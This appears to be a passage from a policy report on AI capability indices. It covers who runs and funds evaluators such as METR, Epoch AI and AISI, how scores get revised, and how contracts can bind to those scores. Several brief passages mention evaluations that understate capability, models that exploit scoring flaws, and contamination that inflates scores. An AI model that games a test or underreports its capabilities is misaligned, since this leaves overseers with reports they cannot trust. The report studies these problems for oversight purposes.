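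## Who could publish AI indices, and who pays them

No national statistical agency appears to publish an index of how capable or safe AI systems are. Research groups, companies, government institutes and international bodies measure this instead, so a drafter who wants to use an index now has to choose an administrator from among them. It helps to ask who pays each one, who gives it access to the models, who sets its method, who can stop publication and who is responsible for errors.

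### Non-profit evaluators and FrontierMath

Epoch AI and METR get most of their funding from philanthropic grants and choose their own methods. Epoch AI can buy access to any model sold to the public, so a developer can't easily keep a released model out of its index. METR often wants to test a model before release or read its hidden reasoning, which only the developer can allow. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to their models, and a developer could withdraw that access if it disliked the findings.

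Epoch AI has taken money from a developer. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a test of very difficult original mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI's role became public on 20 December, when it announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its paper that day. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder.

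OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of them along with their solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them, and no evidence has emerged that it broke the agreement. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the gap doesn't show cheating, but outsiders had no way to rule it out.

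Epoch AI promised to disclose funding and data access, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This only partly fixed the problem, because OpenAI still got the questions and could have paid its own mathematicians to answer them. When Epoch AI added a harder group of problems in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it kept some of them from the company entirely. FrontierMath is one of the tests used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anyone who bases a duty on an index should find out who owns each test in it, as well as who funds the administrator.

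### Commercial publishers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into an index, earns money from subscriptions and private testing. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operator became a venture-backed company in 2025. The company sells evaluation services to developers, including some whose models it ranks.

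A commercial publisher can be more secure than a charity that depends on one donor, and it will lose customers if its figures are obviously wrong. A developer's influence over the publisher depends largely on its share of the publisher's revenue. A publisher can risk annoying a developer that provides 2% of its revenue, but not one that provides 40%. A contract that names a commercial index should require the publisher to disclose how much of its revenue comes from each developer. The parties should also expect the publisher to change or drop the index when its business requires it.

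### The UK institute and the American block

The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, often before their release, and publishes research on the field as a whole. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a finding that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete by themselves was doubling roughly every eight months.

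A contract about one model needs a published value for that model, and AISI might not provide it. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Secrecy may help persuade developers to share unreleased models, but it would also leave the parties to an audit contract unable to tell whether the threshold had been reached.

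AISI relies on voluntary access to models, which turned out to depend on the US government as well as the developers. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models.

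On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* carried the story, and a British official confirmed it in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in software, but the British could only lobby against the request.

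The lobbying apparently worked. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. Asked how long this would last, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

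The block was public for less than three weeks. But if a British law had required an AISI score before hospitals could buy a new model, a foreign government's decision would have forced them to go without the model or buy it without the score during those weeks.

### The American centre

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would hand over models before release. Details of the agreements later disappeared from the government's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. An executive order then asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests, again voluntarily. The White House finished its framework for this testing in August but had not published it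 by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Contracts can hardly rely on these tests while the parties cannot read the method.

The government has since renamed the centre CAISSI, with the second S for "Super". On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. One director had lasted only days. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think closer ties to the president might bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. But if the centre published an index, the White House could learn of an unwelcome score before the public did, and perhaps prevent its publication.

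### The OECD and the EU's scientific panel

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. Experts review the evidence and place AI on a five-level scale in each of nine areas, including language, problem solving and robotics. The indicators describe AI in general, so the OECD doesn't need any developer's permission. A government could use them to begin a retraining programme once AI reached a given level in language. They wouldn't work for the bank's audit contract, which depends on one model's score. Because the scale has only five levels, an indicator could also stay the same for years while AI improved considerably.

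The EU's scientific panel advises on AI and can alert the Commission to risky models, but it does not publish an index. The Commission chooses its members. The EU's advantage over AISI is that the Commission has a legal power to obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation. The AI Act provides this power for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so regular testing for a published index would probably need a broader legal basis.

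| Candidate | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sets the method | Who can stop publication | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donors and some clients | Anyone selling the model; developers before release | Epoch AI | Its management | Epoch AI, mainly through its reputation |
| METR | Donors | Developers, for the deepest tests | METR | Its management; developers, where they set conditions on access | METR, mainly through its reputation |
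| Artificial Analysis and Chatbot Arena | Customers and investors | Anyone selling the model; developers before release | The company | Its owners | The company, under its terms of service |
| AISI | UK taxpayers | Developers, subject to US pressure | AISI | Ministers | Ministers, to Parliament |
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Developers | The centre and the White House | The administration | The administration, to Congress |
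| OECD | Member governments | Not needed | OECD staff and experts | The organisation and its members | The organisation, to its members |
| EU scientific panel | EU budget | The Commission, by law | The Commission, with the panel's advice | The Commission | The Commission, before the EU courts |

A developer that paid for an audit because of a wrong score would generally struggle to recover the money from any of them. The audit contract should therefore specify who bears that cost.

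### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's agency

The heads of two leading developers proposed new institutions in the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July, proposes that industry supply most of the money, because large-scale testing requires expensive staff and computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

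The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and thresholds, and a model that met them would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps quarterly, and replace saturated ones. It would initially consult the leading developers about the tests, but later write its own held-out ones.

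This capability trigger would change as AI improved, unlike the EU's fixed compute threshold. But developers would initially advise on the tests that determine which of them have duties, which is the kind of influence that Esposito and Zhang's model predicts firms will pay for. Quarterly changes would also make planning difficult, because a company that expected to release a model in nine months could see three updates before it knew whether the model was covered.

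Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That is plausible while the duties are light, particularly for a startup looking for investors. It is less plausible once failing a later test could keep a company out of the American market.

The comparison with FINRA also leaves out why FINRA is effective. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join it, and a government agency approves its rules. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could leave if it disliked a result. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

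In June, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares AI to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. A public agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing.

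The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It leaves a capability threshold for later, when dangerous models may need less compute. Amodei's agency could therefore start work without an index, but Hassabis's body would need benchmarks and thresholds from the beginning.

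The main disagreement is over who should have the power to stop a release. Hassabis's body could start sooner, since companies could join before Congress acted, and it could change its tests quickly. Amodei's agency could stop a company that refused to cooperate, but it would give more power to a government that has already used its existing powers abruptly. In June the commerce secretary put two new Anthropic models under export controls, and the company disabled both worldwide for two weeks. To limit such discretion, Anthropic suggests that the regulator might have to go to court or act only on listed violations, such as an independent evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe. Limiting the agency's discretion in this way would make its decisions depend more on the evaluator's findings.

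A federal agency wouldn't settle who does the testing, either. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's own employees do some of its certification work, and investigators criticised this arrangement after two crashes of the 737 MAX. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs, including threshold definitions and organisations to do the assessments, does not exist yet.

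Neither Hassabis's body nor Amodei's agency appears to exist as of early December 2026, although Hassabis wanted his running by the end of the year. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a legal requirement. The administration has a voluntary safety pact with leading companies but has not explained how it will monitor the pact. New York launched a state testing programme on 10 November, with more than 80 scientists and computing from a $500 million public-private partnership. The programme can study only what companies make public, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it could not score an unreleased model.

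### California's evaluators and the companies that hire them

California has gone furthest in writing rules for evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards governing "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work inside the leading developers and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Their recommendations were due in November.

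A registry would help a court check that an evaluator was qualified, but the company under assessment would usually still hire the evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on the laws, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator with five clients that each pay $2 million a year could lose a fifth of its income over one harsh report.

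Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. An evaluator could give a similarly generous result without falsifying anything, for example by running fewer attempts or by stopping the search for better harness settings once the score was well below the threshold.

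Legal requirements could also make evaluations worse. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to comply with the law. He worries that evaluators will then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. But companies can stop voluntary evaluations at any time, so a legal minimum would still be an improvement if it were high enough.

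### Levies, assignment and a right of access

A common fund would end direct payments from developers to evaluators. Every developer above a certain size would pay a compulsory levy, and the fund would pay the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on combined AI revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million, ten times CAISSI's budget. Siegel-Singh and Anthropic both support pooled funding, though Anthropic also mentions government money. The levy should depend on revenue, not test results, or developers would have another reason to keep their scores low.

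The testing budget can affect the score. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers that wanted low scores would therefore have a reason to lobby for a small levy. A law should set a minimum testing budget for each model and let the administrator spend more when a score is close to the threshold.

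Pooled funding achieves little if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The US Senate voted for a similar system for bond ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the system. Random assignment would also be limited in AI because few organisations can test the strongest models. If only three are qualified and one is excluded because it recently worked for the developer, the agency can only choose between two.

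The best evidence for these reforms comes from an experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories had randomly assigned pollution auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. Measuring chimney smoke is also easier than finding out what an AI model can do.

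An evaluator with secure funding can still lose access to models, so access needs its own legal guarantee. Anthropic proposes giving evaluators the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions, and letting them publish nearly anything except confidential information. A law that created these rights should also set a deadline for providing access and a penalty for missing it. Such a law could not have fully protected AISI, because a British law cannot easily force an American company to defy its own government. An administrator outside the United States would be safer with a treaty or a score from an American partner.

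### Should a statistical agency run the tests?

If a statistical agency ran the tests, one body would be responsible for the whole result, and the laws protecting official figures would cover every step. But the agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff and keep rebuilding its test harnesses. It would also need tight security, because a stolen copy of an unreleased model could do serious harm. An agency like the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which already has trouble funding its price collection, could not take on this work.

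The agency could instead certify and publish results from technical bodies such as METR or AISI. It would approve the method, set the release dates, keep the records and refuse to publish results that did not meet its standards. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation similarly accredits statistics that other public bodies produce.

Certification would mean little if the agency only read the paperwork. Suppose technical bodies test 20 models a year and the agency retests four at random. If the original scores for five models were deliberately too low, there is about a 72% chance that the agency would retest at least one of them. It might still miss the problem, because with a standard error of 2 points on each score, two honest tests of the same model would often differ by 3 points, and a 3-point reduction is enough to turn 162 into 159. The agency should also compare each evaluator's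 errors over several years to see whether they tend to favour the developers.

Certification seems the better choice for now, because technical bodies already have the skills and a statistical agency would need years to build them. Anthropic expects that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace the private ones, and it would be sensible to start building one from the staff who do the retesting. Until then, the technical body should be responsible for its tests, and the agency should be responsible for what it publishes and when. A developer that disputes its score should be able to complain to the agency, which could order a second technical body to repeat the test.

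## Revisions, corrections and changes of method

A published score can change even when nobody disputes it, because further results arrive, someone finds a mistake, a test becomes too easy, or the administrator adopts a better calculation. Statisticians use the word "vintage" for a figure as it stood on a given publication date. A contract that names an index but no vintage can leave the parties with two official values for the same model, one above the contract's threshold and one below it.

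### Four reasons why a value changes

The most common reason for a revision is new data. Statistical agencies often publish an estimate before all the survey responses have arrived, then revise it when the rest come in. A model's score on an AI index can also change after more attempts at a test or, on Epoch AI's index, after new results for other models. The earlier figure was the best estimate available at the time, so the parties only need to agree on a date and use the value current on that date.

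If a figure was published in error, the administrator never meant to publish it, so the corrected value should normally bind the parties, but only if the correction comes within an agreed period. Without that time limit, neither side could ever treat a payment as final.

When an administrator replaces a saturated test, the old results remain true, but the next value will come from different questions, so the old threshold no longer has the same meaning. A new method or scale causes the same problem, and the administrator may also recalculate every past value.

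| What happens | Do past values change? | Which value should bind the parties |
|---|---|---|
| New data arrive | Often | The value that stands on a date fixed in the contract |
| The administrator corrects an error | Yes | The corrected value, if it appears within an agreed period |
| The administrator replaces a saturated test | They shouldn't | The old version, until someone converts the threshold |
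| The administrator adopts a new method or scale | Often, for the whole series | The old method, until someone converts the threshold |

### Why American contracts use the unadjusted index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its main consumer price index both with and without seasonal adjustment. The adjustment removes patterns that recur every year, such as higher petrol prices in summer. Each year the bureau re-estimates these patterns and revises up to five years of adjusted values. It treats the unadjusted index as final on publication and recommends it for wage and rent contracts.

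Suppose a union's contract used the seasonally adjusted index, which rose from 300 to 309, and the bureau later revised the 309 to 308.4. The raise should then have been 2.8% instead of 3%, and the employer would have overpaid each worker earning $1,000 a week by $2 a week. Hardly anyone would think that worth recovering. Seasonal adjustment adds little in such a contract anyway, because comparing the same month in two years already removes most of the seasonal pattern.

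A contract can use a figure that is later revised if the contract specifies which version to use. American income tax brackets follow the chained consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises for months after the first release. The tax code uses the latest values available on the day the bureau first publishes its August figure. Later revisions don't change the brackets set with those values, so no one's tax bill is recalculated.

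An index that is final on publication can still contain a serious mistake. Social Security benefits rose by 2.4% in December 1999, based on the published consumer price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then discovered that an error had made the index too low, and Congress passed a law that in effect raised the increase to 2.5%. The parties to a private contract can't expect Congress to step in, so they need their own rule for errors.

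### The British index that contracts kept alive

The formula for the UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) has a known flaw. It often combines price changes for the same kind of item by taking their simple average. If one shop raises the price of a shirt from £10 to £20 and another cuts it from £20 to £10, the price ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, a rise of 25%, even though the shops have only swapped prices. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, correctly gives no change.

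In 2013 the National Statistician concluded that the formula for the UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) did not meet international standards, but kept it because so many people relied on the index. The RPI then lost its status as a National Statistic. Statisticians recommended other measures for new uses, while government bonds, pensions and rail fares continued to follow the RPI.

Small differences in an index add up over long contracts. If the formula adds 0.8 percentage points a year to inflation of 2%, a pension linked to the index ends up about 17% higher after 20 years. Correcting the formula would transfer that money from pensioners to their employers. Both sides have a reasonable case, since the index overstates inflation but investors and workers relied on the published method when they agreed to their terms.

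The wording of a contract can make it harder to leave a flawed index. The pension scheme of the charity Barnardo's let its trustees adopt a replacement for the Retail Prices Index (RPI), but in 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that they could not do so while the RPI still existed. A clause that lets the parties switch only when an index disappears therefore does not help them if the administrator keeps publishing a flawed one.

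British law also required the Chancellor's consent for changes to the RPI that would materially harm holders of certain bonds. In 2020 the Chancellor refused to consent to a reform before 2030, when the last of those bonds matures. The statistics authority plans to bring better methods into the RPI in February 2030, 17 years after the National Statistician's verdict.

An AI administrator could keep an old version of its index for existing contracts and publish a better one for everyone else. Even a saturated test can show whether a model has passed a contract's threshold. If a duty applies above 80% and every new model scores 95%, the test can no longer rank those models but still shows that they are above 80%. However, the duty then applies to nearly everyone, which may not be what the parties wanted.

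### Argentina's growth-linked securities

Argentina had to pay after a dispute over a change of base year. When it restructured its debt in 2005 and 2010, it gave creditors securities that paid out only if total output exceeded a preset level and growth during the year exceeded a set rate. Total payments could not exceed a cap. For 2013 the required growth rate was about 3.22%.

Payments on the securities depended on output measured in 1993 prices. In 2014 Argentina's statistics institute switched to 2004 prices, which changed each industry's weight in total output. Growth for 2013 was about 4.9% on the old basis and about 3.0% on the new one. Argentina concluded that it owed nothing for that year.

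Comparing 3.0% with 3.22% mixes two bases, because the authors of the securities had set the required rate with 1993 prices in mind. The securities provided for a change of base year by multiplying the required output by the ratio of actual output in the new prices to actual output in 1993 prices. Applying that ratio separately to 2012 and 2013 changes the required growth rate as well as the required level:

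adjusted requirement = 1.0322 × (1.030 / 1.049) ≈ 1.0135

The requirement falls to about 1.4%, well below the 3.0% growth. The calculation is equivalent to testing whether growth in 1993 prices exceeded 3.22%.

Investment funds sued in London. In *Palladian Partners v Argentina*, the High Court ruled in April 2023 that Argentina had misapplied the terms for adjusting to a new base and owed a payment. Argentina owed the funds about €643 million, and the total for all holders of the euro securities was about €1.33 billion before interest. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in 2024.

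The new series may well have measured Argentina's economy better, and the judgment doesn't imply otherwise. A statistical agency should be free to improve its methods, but a contract can't simply adopt the new figure while its threshold is still based on the old series. Argentina's securities at least had an adjustment clause, and the parties still spent years in court over how it worked.

### The time horizon that fell below 12 hours

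The same problem can arise quickly with AI. On 20 February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026). METR corrected a mistake in its calculation on 3 March, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corrected value as 11 hours 59 minutes. If a contract had imposed a duty on the developer at 12 hours, the duty would have applied for 11 days and then ended because the corrected value was one minute below the threshold.

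Until March, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all its curves of success against task length slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut their 50% horizons by up to 20%. But the 80% horizons generally rose, because the penalty had lowered them.

The two can move in opposite directions because the 80% horizon also depends on the slope of the curve. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope,

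80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a correction lowers the 50% horizon, h, from 14.5 hours to 12 and raises β from 0.5 to 0.6. The 80% horizon then rises from 54 minutes to 71. The same correction would end a duty that begins at a 50% horizon of 13 hours and start one that begins at an 80% horizon of one hour.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. The original estimate had a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by a METR employee, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the later figure of about 12 hours. If a rule imposed a duty above 12 hours, the correction would have changed the outcome only if the rule used the central estimate. A rule that used the lower end of the interval would have imposed no duty before or after the correction, and one that used the upper end would have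 imposed it both times.

METR's researcher also tried other reasonable ways to calculate the horizon. With only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks that reward optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. With the same slope for every model, the horizon was roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, judging by the adjusted figures METR reports. This version predicted performance on unseen tasks better than METR's usual one. Nguyen and Fithian also found it more accurate on 11 of their 12 measures, then improved on it with a more flexible curve.

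If METR adopted the shared slope, as it would have good reasons to do, the model's time horizon would fall by about 30%, even though the model had made no new attempts and the old calculation contained no error. If a contract treated every recalculation as a correction, the developer could gain or lose a duty whenever statisticians found a better curve.

An administrator therefore has to decide whether it is correcting an error or changing its method. A workable test is whether the earlier calculation departed from the published method. Parties could still disagree about the result. METR called the penalty a mistake, but someone who preferred the higher figure could reply that METR's software had always applied the penalty, so removing it was a change of method. The administrator should give its reasons when it announces the change, and a party that disagrees should be able to ask an independent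 statistician to decide.

### Errors in the tests

Faulty test questions can matter more than statistical errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests in the basket proposed for Article 51. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

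Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 faulty problems and the administrator removes them, its score rises to 400 out of 418, or about 96%. A duty that begins at 90% now applies, even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which inflates their scores. Removing the faulty problems wouldn't correct that inflation.

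OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, so a regulator shouldn't accept such an audit without checking it. But developers run these tests constantly and are well placed to find faults. Epoch AI rated the test "Flawed" in September, which offers some outside support for OpenAI's doubts.

Epoch AI had also corrected its own mathematics test, FrontierMath, in a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, now has 43 problems instead of 50. Results from before and after the update therefore differ in the number of problems as well as the accuracy of the marking. An administrator that has kept the models' answers can mark them again using the corrected solutions. If it has kept only the percentages, it must run the old models again, and some may no longer be available.

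Establishing that a question is wrong also takes work. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, flagged questions on which models that were stronger overall did surprisingly worse than weaker ones. These made up 48% to 58% of GPQA, depending on the group of models used, compared with 4% to 8% of MATH. The proposed basket includes GPQA-diamond, a subset of GPQA, and a test drawn from MATH.

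A flag means only that the pattern of answers is odd. The question might have a wrong official answer, or it might contain a trap that catches stronger models. Hu and colleagues found real faults in some of the flagged questions they inspected, but this doesn't mean half of GPQA is wrong. An administrator should use such methods to choose questions for experts to review, and change scores only after the experts confirm an error.

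### Replacing a saturated test

Most tests eventually become too easy to be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites research that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used tests. Replacements can also saturate quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

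A new version of an index can lower scores across the whole scale even though the models are no less capable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3, which the company introduced in September 2026. If a contract set a threshold of 55 and named only "the Artificial Analysis index", the developer could argue that its duty had ended, and the customer could reply that 55 had always referred to the old version.

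Linking the two versions can prevent this dispute. Suppose the index in the bank's audit contract moves to a new version, and the administrator measures the same five models on both:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 108 |
| B | 148 | 112 |
| C | 156 | 120 |
| D | 164 | 128 |
| E | 172 | 132 |

The average falls from 156 to 120, a drop of 36 points. Subtracting 36 from the old threshold of 160 gives a new one of 124. But the old scores span 32 points and the new ones only 24, so the new scale is also more compressed. Fitting a straight line by least squares allows for this:

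new score = 0.8 × old score − 4.8

The line converts the threshold of 160 to 123.2. Every model in the table is within 1.6 points of the line, and the same two models, D and E, are above the threshold before and after the conversion. But a later model that scores 123.5 would need an audit if the parties used the line, but not if they subtracted 36, which gives a threshold of 124. The parties should agree on the formula before they know which models would exceed the threshold.

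### When linking fails

The straight line works in this example because the models are spread on both sides of 160. If all five had scored below 150, the parties would have to extend the line into a range where they had no evidence. If the old version had saturated at 172, several much stronger models might all score about 172 on it and anywhere from 132 to 160 on the new one, and no formula could recover those differences from the old scores.

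METR's change of tasks shows that even a fixed percentage adjustment can fail when an index is revised. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from about 9 minutes to 6. A conversion based on GPT-5 would raise every threshold by 55%, and one based on GPT-4o would lower them by about a third. Parties converting a threshold between these versions should give most weight to models that score near it.

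Epoch AI's index can add new tests more easily because they overlap with old ones, but few models do well on the newest tests at first. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore probably overestimates the difficulty of those tests somewhat. A model that scores well on one could then receive too high a value, which might fall as more results arrive. A contract that relied on the first value would have applied to a model that a later version of the index put below the threshold.

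*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes a way to get more information from tests that have become too easy. The method uses questions that the best older models all answered correctly, and an AI judge compares how different models reached the right answers. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model had the average ability of the older ones.

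The method failed on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models that appeared in early 2025. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple average in four of the ten periods tested. Linking depends on the same assumption, that a relationship found among older models will hold for newer ones, although the experiment didn't test linking itself. The parties should check the link again when a new kind of model arrives, and set a new threshold if the new model is far from the line.

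### A revision policy

An administrator whose index triggers duties should publish a revision policy before anyone relies on the index, and contracts should refer to that policy. The administrator could give 90 days' notice of a new test or method and explain the change in full. It needs to publish corrections immediately, because a developer that knew about one in advance could rush or delay a release.

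The administrator should publish the old and new versions side by side for perhaps six months. It should measure enough models on both to support a link between their scores, including several models near any threshold it knows about. Running two versions is expensive, particularly for agent tests, so users who need the old one for longer could pay to keep it running. If the link is poor, the old version should remain binding until the parties agree on a new threshold or an independent expert sets one.

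Earlier releases of an index have to remain available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides both versions of its method, the raw data, links to the code and a dated list of updates. An archive for legal use should also keep every value exactly as first published, along with the test harness, the settings and the models' full answers. A court could then establish what the parties knew on the day a duty began, and the administrator could regrade the old answers after finding a faulty question.

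A correction window limits how long a value stays open to change. METR corrected the value for Opus 4.6 after 11 days, which would fall within a 30-day window. Errors in test questions might take much longer to discover, so a longer window is fairer to a developer that a faulty test has harmed. But the customer then has to wait longer for a final value. One compromise is to apply late corrections only to future duties.

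Suppose the bank's contract had required an audit at a 12-hour horizon, and the developer of Opus 4.6 had spent $300,000 on a $2 million audit before METR's correction. Unlike a payment between the parties, the auditor's work can't be returned. The contract could let the developer stop the audit and split the $300,000 equally with the bank. Neither party should owe a penalty for acting on the value METR originally published.

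The parties might also decide that a one-minute difference is too small to undo anything. With a 5% margin, a correction would cancel an existing duty only if it lowered the horizon below 11 hours 24 minutes, so the audit of Opus 4.6 would go ahead. A margin creates a new boundary that people can argue about, but it would prevent most reversals over differences far smaller than the measurement error. If a correction triggers a new duty, that duty should begin when the administrator publishes the corrected value, because a developer can't commission an audit retroactively.

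## The delay between a change in AI and its appearance in the index

Even if it is never revised, an index value describes AI at the time of testing, which can be months before the value has legal effect. In the meantime, the developer may already be using or selling a model above the threshold, and may be training a better one.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that is above 160, the threshold in the bank's audit contract. The audit could become due six months later:

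| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| The developer uses the model internally before outsiders get access | 90 |
| The administrator tests the model | 14 |
| Reviewers check the results and the developer reports errors | 21 |
| The parties wait for the next scheduled release of the index | 15 |
| The contract gives the developer time before the duty applies | 40 |
| Total | 180 |

These numbers are invented, but three months of internal use is realistic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models: one finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The July model was still unreleased on 5 November, and staff were already using such models in their research.

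METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, which should take a day. In practice, testing usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Review sometimes takes much longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, so the delay may have done little harm. But a duty that depended on METR's judgement would have begun almost four months late.

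A monthly release calendar adds about 15 days on average. The last stage is the easiest to shorten because the parties choose its length.

### How far behind a published value can be

If a quantity doubles every d months and the published figure is L months old, then

true value = published value × 2^(L/d)

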